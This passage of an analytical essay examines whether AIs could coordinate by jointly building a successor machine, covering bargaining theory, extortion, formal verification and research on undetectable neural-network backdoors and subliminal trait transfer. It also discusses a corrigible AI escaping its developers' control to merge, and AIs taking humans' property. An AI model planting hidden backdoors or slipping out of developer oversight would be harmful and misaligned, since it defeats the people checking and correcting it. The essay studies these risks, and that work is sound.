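So far A and B have known each other's payoffs. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which A and B are countries that may go to war over territory. A offers B a share, and they fight if B refuses. Only B knows whether its army is strong. If A thinks B is probably weak, it will offer too little, and a strong B will fight. A strong B could avoid the war by admitting inspectors, but it keeps them out because they would also discover the weak point in its defences, which A could then attack.

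Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, found that when players have private information, even binding conditional commitments let them reach only agreements that are also "incentive compatible", meaning that nobody gains by lying about what they know. DiGiovanni and Clifton removed that limit by letting the commitments cover disclosure too. B's device reveals B's secrets only if A's device is the agreed one, which already commits A to making a reasonable offer and leaving the weak point alone. A player who submits any other device learns nothing and faces the punishment.

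Their theorem assumes that disclosures are true. M could help with the rest of the problem by reading the inspectors' report on B's army without passing it to A, but A would still need to know that the report was honest.

If a third party, C, deviates from the agreement, A and B have to punish it together. If they randomise separately, C may be able to get more than its security level. For example, if C hides in one of several bunkers, it is more likely to survive when A and B independently choose which to bomb than when they follow a shared secret plan. Kalai and colleagues extend their theorem to any number of players by letting the punishers coordinate.

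Programs that simulate each other may also never finish, because each now has to start two simulations, each of which starts two more. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) solves this by having all the programs use the same random numbers. It also proves that without shared randomness such programs can't achieve every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem. A single joint machine has an advantage here because it can make one random draw for everyone.

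A Nash equilibrium rules out only deviations by one player at a time. A and B might both abandon a three-way plan and build a machine without C, and these theorems do not protect C against that.

### Language models that read each other's strategies

Large language models can read and write programs, so researchers have begun to have them play these games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing whether models can understand a strategy from its code. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly for 88% of the programs when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and for 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Programs that make random choices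 were harder to classify.

Copies of the model Kimi K2 then wrote programs to play against each other, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program received its opponent's code as input and played ten rounds. Each model could then inspect its opponent's last program and write a new one, and this happened ten times in each of ten runs. Some models were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped.

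The programs relied most on their opponent's code at the start, and later mostly reacted to earlier moves. In a simulated population where more successful types spread, the population could settle on either the cooperative type or the deceptive one. In a second game, about collecting coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers displaced both. These results are only weak evidence for cooperation through visible code, because over ten rounds a program can do well by copying its opponent's previous move, without reading any code.

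*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) used strategies written in ordinary English instead of programs. One player, the dictator, reads the other's strategy and either splits 60 units equally or takes them all. Claude Opus 4.6 applied nine strategies in all 81 ordered pairings, including each strategy against itself. The strategy that shared only with those who would share with it scored highest, at 59.1. "Always share" came second to last with 48.1, and "always take" came last with 40.4. Two other models made the same decision as Claude Opus 4.6 in 79 and 78 of the 81 pairings.

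The payoffs in Glass's game are more favorable to cooperators than those in the prisoner's dilemma above. Glass counts each extra unit as worth less than the one before, so a player who receives a share gains about five times what the giver loses. In the prisoner's dilemma, if A cooperates, B's cooperation is worth 3 to A, and A gives up 2 by not defecting. Even in Glass's game, though, a population that always takes is in Nash equilibrium.

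The experiment also depends on a trusted third party, the model that applies the strategies. When two players would each share only if the other would, both sharing and both taking are equally consistent outcomes. The model chose sharing, which Glass attributes to the model and not to the strategies. Parties with more at stake would want the text to specify which outcome applies.

Real parties will rarely see each other's programs perfectly. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this by giving each program only a probabilistic belief about its opponent, and found that more transparency made more cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma. For example, suppose B defects if it detects a swapped program, which happens with probability p, and cooperates otherwise. By cheating, A gets an average of 5(1 − p) + p = 5 − 4p, which is no better than the 3 it gets by cooperating if p is at least one half.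 If a successful betrayal were worth 101 to A instead of 5, p would have to be at least 0.98.

### Whether merging and reading code are "equal in power"

For two players who know each other's payoffs and submit simultaneously, the proof confirms Wei Dai's conjecture that the two approaches are "equal in power". It doesn't need his assumption that the AIs would all adopt the same decision procedure. Dai also added a step to G_M in which the players decide, after M is built, whether to transfer their resources. This step doesn't change the result if M can detect whether a transfer is complete and plays the fallback of whoever did transfer.

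But G_M overstates what joint construction can enforce, because it makes the fallbacks binding even when the plans don't match. Suppose B has one more option in the prisoner's dilemma, an attack that leaves both sides with −10 whatever A does. B would never choose it freely, so A can refuse every deal and still expect 1. In G_M, however, B can submit the attack as its fallback, which lowers A's security level to −10. In one equilibrium, both then submit the plan "A cooperates, B defects", and A accepts 0 because refusing would bring −10.

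If A declines to build anything with B, no joint machine exists to carry out the attack, and B has no reason to carry it out itself. To make the threat binding, B would first have to replace itself with a machine that A had watched being built, and A could refuse to watch. In the original prisoner's dilemma B doesn't need to bind itself, because the punishment is to defect, which B would do anyway. Where carrying out a threat would harm the party that made it, joint construction by itself enforces fewer agreements than G_M does, and those it can't enforce include agreements obtained by blackmail. However, A is safe only while M is unfinished. If M's program contains the attack as B's fallback and B has already transferred its weapons, A can no longer back out without being attacked, so A needs to read the fallbacks as carefully as the plan.

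## Which program both parties would accept

M will enforce a lopsided or wasteful program as reliably as a fair one, so A and B have to find a program that each prefers to having no joint machine. If M only has to scrap some weapons, they can list its duties. Wei Dai was thinking of a machine that takes over everything two AIs own and acts for them from then on. Nobody could list that machine's duties in advance, so it needs a goal that covers situations the parties never thought of.

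### The weighted sum

In July 2008, Wei Dai proposed giving M a weighted sum of the two parties' utility functions:

U_M = w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B

Here w, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much A's interests count. M would also need beliefs about which actions lead to which results, and Wei Dai suggested averaging the parties' beliefs as well.

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi seems to support the weighted sum. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy gives one party more without giving the other less. Harsanyi showed that if A and B share the same beliefs, every Pareto-optimal policy for M maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights. A and B have no reason to settle for any other kind of policy, so they seem to need only to agree on w.

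Less than two months later, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) described two cases in which the parties would refuse to build such a machine, one because of their goals and the other because of their beliefs.

### Paperclips and staples

A wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and B wants to turn it into staples. A's payoff is 1 if at least 60% of the reachable universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. B's payoff depends on staples in the same way. At most one of them can succeed, and both fail if, for instance, they fight a war that ruins them or each convert half the universe.

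Suppose they build M with w = ½, and M would have a 99% chance of reaching the paperclip goal if it tried, and a 98% chance of reaching the staple goal if it tried that instead. Paperclips are then worth ½ × 0.99 = 0.495 to M, and staples ½ × 0.98 = 0.49, so M makes paperclips and B gets nothing. If B can work this out beforehand, it will refuse to merge.

Tossing a coin between the two goals would give both parties a fair chance, but M values the toss at 0.4925, the average of the two figures, which can't exceed the larger one. Changing w doesn't help. Once B's weight rises above about 0.5025, M drops paperclips and A gets nothing. At the exact weight where the goals tie, M is indifferent between paperclips, staples and the coin toss, so it has no reason to choose the toss. Harsanyi's theorem still holds, since the coin toss maximises the weighted sum at that weight, but the policies that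 leave one party with nothing maximise it too.

Dai concluded that two rational AIs might agree to merge only if the resulting machine is "irrational", meaning that it prefers a lottery to each of the lottery's possible outcomes.

Vladimir Slepnev later suggested avoiding this by having A and B bargain over a probability distribution from which M draws its weights, instead of over the weights themselves. Here M could set w to 1 or 0 with equal probability. A then has a 49.5% chance of success and B a 49% chance, and after the draw M is an ordinary maximiser with one goal. The method also works for dividing a dollar when every cent is worth the same to both parties. A weighted sum would give the whole dollar to whoever has the larger weight, while a random draw can give each party 50 cents on average. As with any joint coin toss, M must already hold both parties' resources when it draws, or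 the loser will withdraw.

Wei Dai thought each AI would insist on a chance close to 50%, but the chance each would accept depends on what it could expect without a merger. Suppose each party has a 40% chance of winning a war, and there is a 20% chance that the war ruins both. Each then gains from any draw that gives it more than a 40% chance. M avoids the 20% chance of ruin, and the parties can divide that 20% between them in many ways.

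### The safe

In Wei Dai's other example, A and B find an alien artifact that looks like a safe with a combination lock. A plaque says they can try to open it the next day, for $1 an attempt. Each party values the contents at 3 and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure that its guess at the combination is right, but their guesses differ because they started with different beliefs.

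If A and B stay apart, each tries its own guess, because it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from an attempt that costs 2. Suppose instead that they merge into a machine, M, that averages their beliefs. A gives its own guess a 90% chance and B's guess almost none, and B does the opposite, so M gives each guess about 45%. M then expects only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 from an attempt that costs 2, so it tries neither combination. Both parties would have preferred to try, and they can foresee what M will do, so both refuse to merge.

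The problem comes from the averaged beliefs, which neither party holds. Drawing the weights at random doesn't fix it, because A and B already agree about what the contents are worth.

### Letting the machine settle the parties' bets

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, worked out what a Pareto-optimal policy looks like when the parties disagree about the facts. Their example is a robot that has to divide a cake between two people, A and B. Each person gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half a cake and 30 from a whole one. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but A is 90% sure it will be red, and B is 90% sure it will be green.

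If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each person gets 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to A when the cake is red and to B when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy, though one of them will get no cake.

A machine with fixed weights can't follow it. Such a machine gives A the whole cake only if 30w is at least 20, where w is A's weight, so w must be at least two-thirds. Giving B the whole cake when it is green would require B's weight to be at least two-thirds too, but the weights add up to 1.

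The weights therefore have to change as M learns. Critch and Russell proved that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some starting weights w_A and w_B, M always chooses an action that maximises

w_A × P_A × E_A + w_B × P_B × E_B

P_A is the probability, under A's original beliefs, of everything M has observed so far, given M's own actions. E_A is A's expected utility from the action under A's own beliefs. P_B and E_B are the same quantities for B. M therefore uses each party's own beliefs to evaluate that party's interests, and gives more weight to the party whose beliefs have better predicted M's observations. An earlier version of the work, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), gave the same two conditions for a machine that serves two players.

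If the starting weights are equal and the cake is red, giving all of it to A scores ½ × 0.9 × 30 = 13.5, cutting it in half scores 10, and giving all of it to B scores 1.5. If A and B had the same beliefs, P_A and P_B would always be equal and the weights would never shift, which is Harsanyi's case.

The rule also fixes the problem with the merger over the safe. M spends A's dollar on A's guess and B's dollar on B's guess, and gives the contents to whoever guessed right. Each party expects 2.7, the same as it would alone, so neither has a reason to refuse.

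Both parties would accept this program because each expects the other to lose, but it isn't obviously wise. At most one guess can be right, so if we count the parties' units as equal, M gives up dollars worth 4 for contents worth at most 3. An outsider who was confident in one guess would tell the parties to pay for that one, but no outsider would tell them to pay for both, whatever the outsider believed about the combination.

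Critch and Russell therefore assume that A and B know each other's beliefs, have taken them into account and still disagree. This is a demanding assumption. Paying for a guess makes sense only if its chance of being right is above two-thirds, since 3 × ⅔ = 2. If A learns that B is just as sure of a different combination, A's confidence in its own might well fall below two-thirds. If the same happens to B, both will want to keep their dollars rather than bet.

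The shifts can also become extreme over a long period. If A's beliefs give each day's events twice the probability that B's beliefs do, A's weight relative to B's doubles every day and grows 1,024-fold in ten days. M then does almost nothing for B. B agreed to this because it expected events to favour its own beliefs, but it may regret the deal. Critch and Russell note that such contracts help only if the parties remain willing to uphold them after the bets have been settled. Joint construction removes that condition, because by then B has nothing left to withdraw. B must therefore be very sure of its beliefs before the hand-over.

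Wei Dai later suggested that AIs expecting to merge would adopt a way of making decisions that merging preserves, so M would decide the same way as A and B. He suspected that updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before observing anything, might already have this property, but he hadn't spent much time working it out.

### Giving both parties a reason to join

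A program can be Pareto-optimal and still be unacceptable to one of the parties. A robot that always gave A the whole cake would be Pareto-optimal, because any change would leave A with less, but B would refuse to help build it.

By July 2009 Wei Dai had replaced his original rule for combining utilities and beliefs with cooperative game theory, the study of what parties can agree on when their agreements are binding. He reasoned that only a solution from cooperative game theory ensures that each AI has enough incentive to merge. Such a solution rules out any program that gives either party less than it would get without a deal.

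The starting point also matters because utility has no natural unit. If we multiply all of A's utilities by ten, A makes the same choices, but a machine that adds A's utilities to B's will favour A heavily. "Equal weights" therefore has no meaning until someone decides how A's units compare with B's.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way round this, which is to choose the agreement that maximises (U_A − d_A) × (U_B − d_B). Here U_A and U_B are the parties' utilities under the agreement, and d_A and d_B are their utilities without one. Multiplying all of A's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the same agreement still has the largest product.

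Suppose that in a war the paperclip maker would have a 50% chance of winning and the staple maker a 30% chance, with a 20% chance that both are ruined. If M is sure to achieve whichever goal it pursues, and p is the chance that it pursues paperclips, the product of the two parties' gains over war is (p − 0.5) × (0.7 − p), which is largest at p = 0.6. Each party's chance of success is then 10 percentage points higher than in a war, and the paperclip maker keeps its 20-point advantage.

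Nash's solution is one of several, and the others can lead to different outcomes. Slepnev thought that AIs could manage enforcement easily enough and that bargaining was the hard part. He wrote that repeated attempts to find a "fair" way to choose among Pareto-optimal outcomes had failed. He also suggested that wars happen only when the two sides lack common knowledge of who would win, since otherwise they could agree on the likely result and avoid the losses of fighting.

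Wei Dai thought that enforcement was usually the bigger obstacle. In his example, country A has a 90% chance of conquering country B, in a war that would cost each side $1 trillion. They could roll a ten-sided die instead and save the money. But if A loses the roll and nobody can enforce the deal, A can attack anyway, and B's chance of escaping conquest falls from 10% to 1%. A joint machine that controlled both armies would make the die roll worth accepting. But if A and B disagreed about their strength, they would still need a way to agree on the odds.

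### Bargaining and extortion

A solution that depends on what each party would get without a deal also gives each party a reason to make the other's no-deal outcome worse. Suppose A and B each get 3 if they stay apart and can share 10 if they merge. Nash's solution gives them 5 each. Before the talks begin, A builds a device that would destroy everything B has. B would now get 0 without a deal, so Nash's solution gives A 6.5 and B 3.5, even though A never uses the device.

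B can build such a device too. Both parties then get 0 without a deal, and the split returns to 5 each, minus what they spent on the weapons. One contributor to a LessWrong discussion about merging raised this objection and predicted an arms race that would last until negotiation became more profitable. Another replied that AIs would skip the race because their bargaining would account for what each side could do. That would avoid the losses from fighting, but A still has a reason to build the device if building it first can raise its share.

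M's program would ideally ignore threats and count only legitimate bargaining positions. Slepnev thought telling these apart was the hardest part of the problem. One test is what A would have done if B could not pay. If A would have had no use for the device, the device is extortion. The test is harder to apply if A plans a dam that would dry up B's fields and offers to cancel it for a price. A may want the electricity, or it may have planned the dam only to sell the cancellation. The dam and the payoffs could be the same in both cases, so B would need to know A's motives, which A has good reason to misreport.

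Wei Dai suggested setting the starting point artificially. Each member of a group gets an AI with that member's utility function, and at a fixed date a random draw selects one AI to take control of everything. Until then, the AIs negotiate for something they all prefer to the draw. Each AI would treat any outcome worse than the draw as equal to the draw, so nobody could gain by threatening it with something worse.

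A commenter objected that powerful members would never give up their advantages for an equal chance in a lottery. This objection is serious when no authority can make them take part. The defence against threats also has a drawback, because an AI that treats a disaster as no worse than the lottery draw has no reason to prevent the disaster.

### Rewriting one's preferences before the talks

Suppose A wants 6 units of something that B wants none of, and they agree to split the difference, which gives 3. If A says it wants 12, the midpoint becomes 6, which is what it really wanted. B can't prevent this by reading A's utility function directly, because A can rewrite itself before the inspection so that it sincerely wants 12, and B will find no lie. The midpoint will still be 6, which will disappoint the rewritten A but is what the original A wanted.

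Wei Dai replied that this is a standard concern in bargaining theory and that AIs would have to solve it anyway before they could negotiate, but he didn't explain how. A and B could bargain over what A wanted at some earlier date, but B would then need proof of A's past code, which joint construction was supposed to make unnecessary. They could also stop asking for utility functions and just accept or reject complete programs. If A exaggerated, B could then call its bluff, as in ordinary haggling, but A wouldn't be bluffing if its preferences had really changed.

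### Goals that nobody has written down

The weighted sum assumes that each party has a utility function. *why should we expect ais to coordinate well*, a question posted in February 2023, objected that AIs seem increasingly unlikely to have explicit ones. In that case, saying that AIs could merge their utility functions is not much better than saying that humans could. The post compared AIs reading each other's code to people trying to coordinate by reading each other's brain scans.

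Wei Dai answered that AIs might not need a formula. They could isolate the parts of their neural networks that encode their values and train M to maximise a weighted average of those parts' outputs. He conceded that they would probably still have to inspect the networks to set the weights. If some AIs' values can't be separated from the rest of their networks, he expected AIs with separable values to outcompete them, because those AIs could merge and gain from better coordination. He also expected AIs that improve themselves to end up with an explicit statement of their values, because this protects them from drift and manipulation.

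These are predictions, and the argument that separable AIs will win depends on merging being a large advantage, which is also in dispute. His more cautious reply is stronger. AIs without utility functions could still negotiate and build a successor whose values are a compromise, just as people draft constitutions without writing down a formula for what they want. The parties would then have to check that a trained network really has the goals they agreed on, which is itself hard. A machine with a narrow task, such as scrapping weapons, avoids the objection because it needs only instructions.

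### Developers who keep control

Wei Dai raised another difficulty in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. An AI is "corrigible" in his sense if it lets people shut down or change both it and its successors. He thought such an AI could not merge with one that isn't corrigible, or that is corrigible in a different way.

Suppose A is corrigible and B is not. M is A's successor, so A's developers must be able to change it. But they could then rewrite M to serve A alone after B has handed over its resources, so B will refuse to join. If M's program prevents the developers from changing it, B may be satisfied, but A can't agree without escaping its developers' control. Wei Dai concluded that safety methods meant to keep an AI competitive must also preserve its ability to coordinate with other AIs.

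The developers may want a barrier to merging. If they favour the merger, they can negotiate too. When both AIs have developers, M could require both groups' consent for any change. Neither group could then seize M, but either could block an urgent repair. Allowing each group to shut M down alone would solve that problem, but either could then threaten a shutdown.

### Will AIs merge at all?

The economist Robin Hanson hoped that law would keep the peace between people and machines. In a passage quoted in *Strategic implications*, he compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need neighbours who respect their property. Hanson thought people could live comfortably on their savings if robots applied the same law to people as to each other.

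Wei Dai replied that AIs that can merge would not need law to keep the peace among themselves, so trying to preserve human legal institutions for them would probably be futile. Hanson also pointed out that even agents with identical values can coordinate badly. Wei Dai answered that most real coordination costs seem to come from conflicting values. This is plausible for office politics, but people who want the same thing can still coordinate badly when they act on different information.

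Matthew Barnett, another sceptic, argued that AIs' ability to coordinate will grow gradually. People would see power concentrating and could pull back, and they would probably hand over control while AIs coordinate only modestly better than humans. He expected law and trade to last among agents of unequal strength because they cost less than war. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), he favoured bringing AIs into the legal system, with the right to own themselves and make contracts. Wei Dai objected that gradual progress doesn't stop later AIs from acting as a single agent, and that the problem may have no solution once AIs are in control.

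They also disagreed about whether current AIs can merge. Barnett said they can't, and Wei Dai pointed out that engineers routinely merge models by combining their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Barnett answered that he had meant combining two agents' goals, and he doubted that combining weights reliably does this. He is right that the practice is poor evidence for the kind of merger Wei Dai proposed, but it isn't evidence against it either.

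In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026), Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories, said that "merging seems stupid to me" and that he couldn't see the point of it. He thought it was clearly more useful to simulate a business partner in a thousand situations to see whether the partner would commit fraud.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi expects AIs to rely on property rights. If the most capable AIs took everything humans own, less capable AIs would fear that they were next, and even the most capable would expect newer models to overtake them. Assadi acknowledges that the argument fails if AIs gain more from switching to another arrangement than they lose by switching. One alternative he considers is property rights only for entities with superhuman coordination ability.

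*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for the opposite view. AIs might build one successor to pursue their combined goals, or oversee the construction of a third AI that both trust. People could not join such a deal, because they couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them. An AI that robbed humans also wouldn't lose the trust of other AIs, just as a farmer who takes eggs from a hen doesn't look like a thief to the neighbours.

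Others leave the question open. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, Beren (2026) expects competing AIs to develop cooperative values similar to ours, but lists merging among the things that could prove him wrong. He said the usual assumptions of economics largely disappear if agents can combine instead of trading. Wei Dai's November 2025 list *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* still includes the risk that AIs' high ability to coordinate will concentrate resources and power.

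The point of merging, which Assadi asked about, is that it binds parties when no court can. Two AIs under a legal system strong enough to punish either of them can sign a contract and remain separate, which avoids most of the difficulties of writing a program for M. Merging becomes attractive when the AIs are too powerful for any court, or when the deal covers so much that an AI that successfully betrayed the other could ignore the court's judgment.

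## Checking that the program does what was agreed

Suppose A and B have agreed on what M should do, and A's engineers bring a finished program. If the engineers tell B that it "implements the agreement", they could mean that the code is exactly the text both sides approved, that it meets an agreed specification (a precise statement of what the program must do), or that M will behave as both parties expect.

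B can check in seconds that the program's text matches the approved version. Each party runs the file through a hash function, which turns it into a short fingerprint, and compares the result with the approved version's fingerprint. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same fingerprint. But the check won't reveal a backdoor that B missed when approving the text.

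Showing that the code meets a specification requires a proof, and that proof rules out any backdoor that would violate the specification. M may still behave in ways B didn't expect, because the specification may allow something B never thought of. No computation can check the code against expectations that B hasn't written down.

### Rice's theorem

In the early 1950s the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can examine the text of an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether the program has a given behavioral property. This holds for any property that depends only on what a program does and that some programs have and others lack.

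To see why, suppose B had a checker that could always tell whether a program will ever send B's gold to A. For any program Q that has nothing to do with gold, we could write a new program that runs Q and, if Q finishes, sends B's gold to A. The checker's answer about the new program would reveal whether Q ever finishes. Deciding that for every program is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936, so B's checker can't exist.

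This would be a serious problem if A could present any program and B had to judge it. Vladimir Slepnev's hard case, where two programs are meant to agree but neither can establish this by reading the other, has that form. But in joint construction, A and B choose the program, and they can refuse any that comes without a proof. They will reject some harmless programs, but they can rewrite those to make proofs easier.

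The parties need a proof that the program does what they agreed, because M has too many possible states to check them all. Its memory is finite, so an exhaustive check is possible in principle and Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply, but a single megabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8 million possible states.

### Programs that carry their own proofs

George Necula and Peter Lee developed proof-carrying code in the 1990s for computers that have to run programs from strangers. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), described three stages:

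1. **Certification.** The producer compiles the program and writes a proof that it obeys a safety policy, which the receiver has published.
2. **Validation.** The receiver uses the code to compute a logical formula, the "verification condition". If the formula is provable, the code obeys the policy. The receiver then checks that the producer's proof really proves this formula.
3. **Execution.** The receiver runs the program as often as it likes, with no further checks.

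The receiver computes the formula itself, so the producer can't substitute a proof about another program. If somebody alters the code or the proof in transit, validation normally fails. If it still succeeds, the code still obeys the policy.

Finding a proof can take great ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical because each step must follow from earlier steps by a fixed rule. A's engineers can therefore write both the program and the proof without B having to trust them. Both parties receive the program and the proof, so each can run its own checker.

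B still has to trust its checker, which is also a program. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) tried to minimize the code that must be trusted, and got it below 2,700 lines. Systems that ran Java programs at the time required users to trust between 50,000 and 200,000 lines.

Of those 2,700 lines, 1,865 were for stating the theorem to be proved about each program rather than checking proofs. The theorem was that, on a Sparc processor, the program would never execute an illegal instruction or touch memory outside a given range. Of the 1,865 lines, 1,465 described the processor's instructions and their effects. A mistake in these lines would be dangerous, because the checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. An axiom that contradicted the others would be worse, because anyone could then prove anything.

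Each party must read the axioms, the theorem, every definition the theorem depends on, and the checker, but it can skip the proof, however long it is. Appel and colleagues' theorem was about the processor's own instructions, so the parties didn't need to trust a compiler, though they still had to trust the chip. But the theorem covered only which parts of memory the program touches, so a program that gave everything B owns to A could satisfy it.

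### An escrow program with a gap in its specification

Suppose A wants to buy B's gold bar for 100 silver coins, and M will hold both until noon. The program has four rules:

1. When A puts in 100 coins, record that A has paid.
2. When B puts in the bar, record that B has delivered.
3. Until noon, return either party's deposit if it asks.
4. At noon, if M has both records, open B's drawer for A and A's drawer for B. Otherwise open each drawer for its owner.

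The parties agree on this specification:

- M gives B the coins only if B has delivered the bar.
- M gives A the bar only if A has paid the coins.
- Until noon, each party can take back its own deposit.

For the first requirement, the programmers have to prove that whenever M gives B the coins, B has delivered the bar. They use an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no step can make false. Here the invariant is "if M has a record that B delivered, then B has put in the bar". It is true at the start because M has no records. Rule 2 creates the record only when the bar goes in, and no other rule creates it, so the invariant always holds. Rule 4 gives B the coins only if the record exists, so B must already have delivered the bar. The other two requirements are just as easy to prove.

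At 11:59, B asks for the bar back. M returns it under rule 3 but keeps its record that B delivered it. At noon, M gives B the 100 coins and opens an empty drawer for A. The program has met its specification, because B did deliver the bar before taking it back.

A proof can find this kind of error only if the theorem to be proved rules it out. The parties could have prevented this one by requiring that M give B the coins only if it gives A the bar at the same moment. The programmers would then have needed a stronger invariant, "if M has a record that B delivered, then the bar is in the drawer". Rule 3 makes this false, so the proof would have failed and revealed the missing instruction, which is to erase the record when M returns a deposit.

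Even the better specification does not define what counts as a gold bar. M can identify a bar only from its sensor readings, and B might put in gilded lead. Each party would be wise to list the outcomes it fears before seeing any code, and to demand a proof that the specification excludes each one.

AI is making proofs easier to obtain. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an AI model, and the Xena Project reported in November that about 45% of them came with proof code that a computer can check. But a theorem in mathematics often has a short statement that experts already understand, while the specification for M would be long and new. If AI can write the code and the proof, most of the remaining work for A and B is to decide what the specification should say and to read it carefully.

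### When the program is a neural network

A and B can feasibly write a specification for a machine that swaps coins for gold. But the machine Wei Dai imagined, which takes over everything two AIs own, would probably need a trained neural network to make its decisions. A and B can check that they have the same network by comparing fingerprints of its weights. They would still know very little about what it will do, because nobody designed the weights to follow a readable plan, and tests cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

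In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can exploit this. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a network that approves or refuses loans. The network is accurate on the bank's tests, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing the application very slightly. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

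Their proofs cover two kinds of inspector. The first can only send inputs to the network and see the outputs. If digital signatures can't be forged, a trainer can put a backdoor in any classifier (a network that sorts inputs into categories) so that this inspector can't feasibly find even one input on which the altered network differs from the original. The second inspector also has all the weights and the training data, but can still miss a backdoor in certain simple networks with one hidden layer, provided that some well-studied mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm. In this second case, the trainer uses the prescribed data and training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers.

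The results for an inspector with full access were weaker than they look. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in one of the two constructions, somebody without the key can efficiently do better than the trainer can with it. They also proved a stronger result for deep networks that take whole numbers as inputs and have a first layer of fixed random weights that compresses the input. The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.

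In such a network, the trainer can know a secret that lets them find two different inputs with almost the same output. If A had trained the network and M used it to recognise warheads, for example, A might be able to pass off a decoy as a real one. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret can efficiently find such a pair. Honest networks of this kind contain such pairs too, but no one knows where they are. The honest and dishonest versions are so alike statistically that B couldn't reliably tell from the weights which one it had been given, even with unlimited computing power.

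None of this proves that every large language model could hide such a backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues mention an earlier construction that covers some language models, but it depends on a form of code-scrambling far too inefficient for practical use.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, found a limit on what an attacker can hide. Suppose the rule that decides when a backdoor fires enters training only through the labels on the data. If the attacker's training procedure can teach the network that rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can learn it by running the same procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the proof.

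This helps B only if B has examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor, and a careful attacker would make the inputs that set it off rare. The proof also doesn't cover a trainer who tampers with the random numbers or writes to the weights directly, the methods used in the known cryptographic backdoors.

Sometimes B can remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands to remove unseen germs. They illustrate it with a program that adds correctly except on a scattered minority of sums. To compute 7 + 5, B picks a random number, say 3, and uses the program to compute 7 + 3 and 5 − 3, then to add the two answers, 10 and 2. B repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result. An attacker gains nothing by planting an error at 7 + 5, because B almost never uses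 the program to compute that sum.

They proved that similar methods work when the correct answers closely follow certain simple mathematical functions, including linear functions and polynomials. M might use this for some measurements. But the most important decisions, such as whether to honour a disputed claim or how to respond to an attack, are unlikely to follow a polynomial, so the method offers little protection for them.

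### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A network can also pick up preferences that nobody can see in its training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, "subliminal learning", in 2025. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they prompted a language model, the teacher, to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, by training it further on the teacher's output. The student sometimes took on the teacher's obsession, although its fine-tuning data contained only numbers.

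In the standard experiment, which *Mechanist* (2026) sets out step by step, the student starts from the same base model as the teacher. Researchers first discard any output that has formatting faults or might be related to the trait. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that the format filter removed 23–38% of the data in the original number experiments. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also showed it in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

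Ordinary prose can also pass a trait from one model to another. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase text faithfully. Training a student model on the paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The student picked up the preference even when the text expressed dislike of the animal.

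This matters to A and B if one of their own models writes any of M's training data. B could read every line of A's contribution, find nothing wrong, and still get a machine that favours A, though A might not have intended it. The parties could avoid text written by either side's models, or start M from new random weights so that it doesn't share a base model with A or B. Starting from new weights is less certain to work, since the standard experiment tests only students that share a base model with their teacher.

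Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. If that is right, training the whole network might prevent the effect. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* reports that seven traits mostly faded or held steady when passed repeatedly from model to model. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

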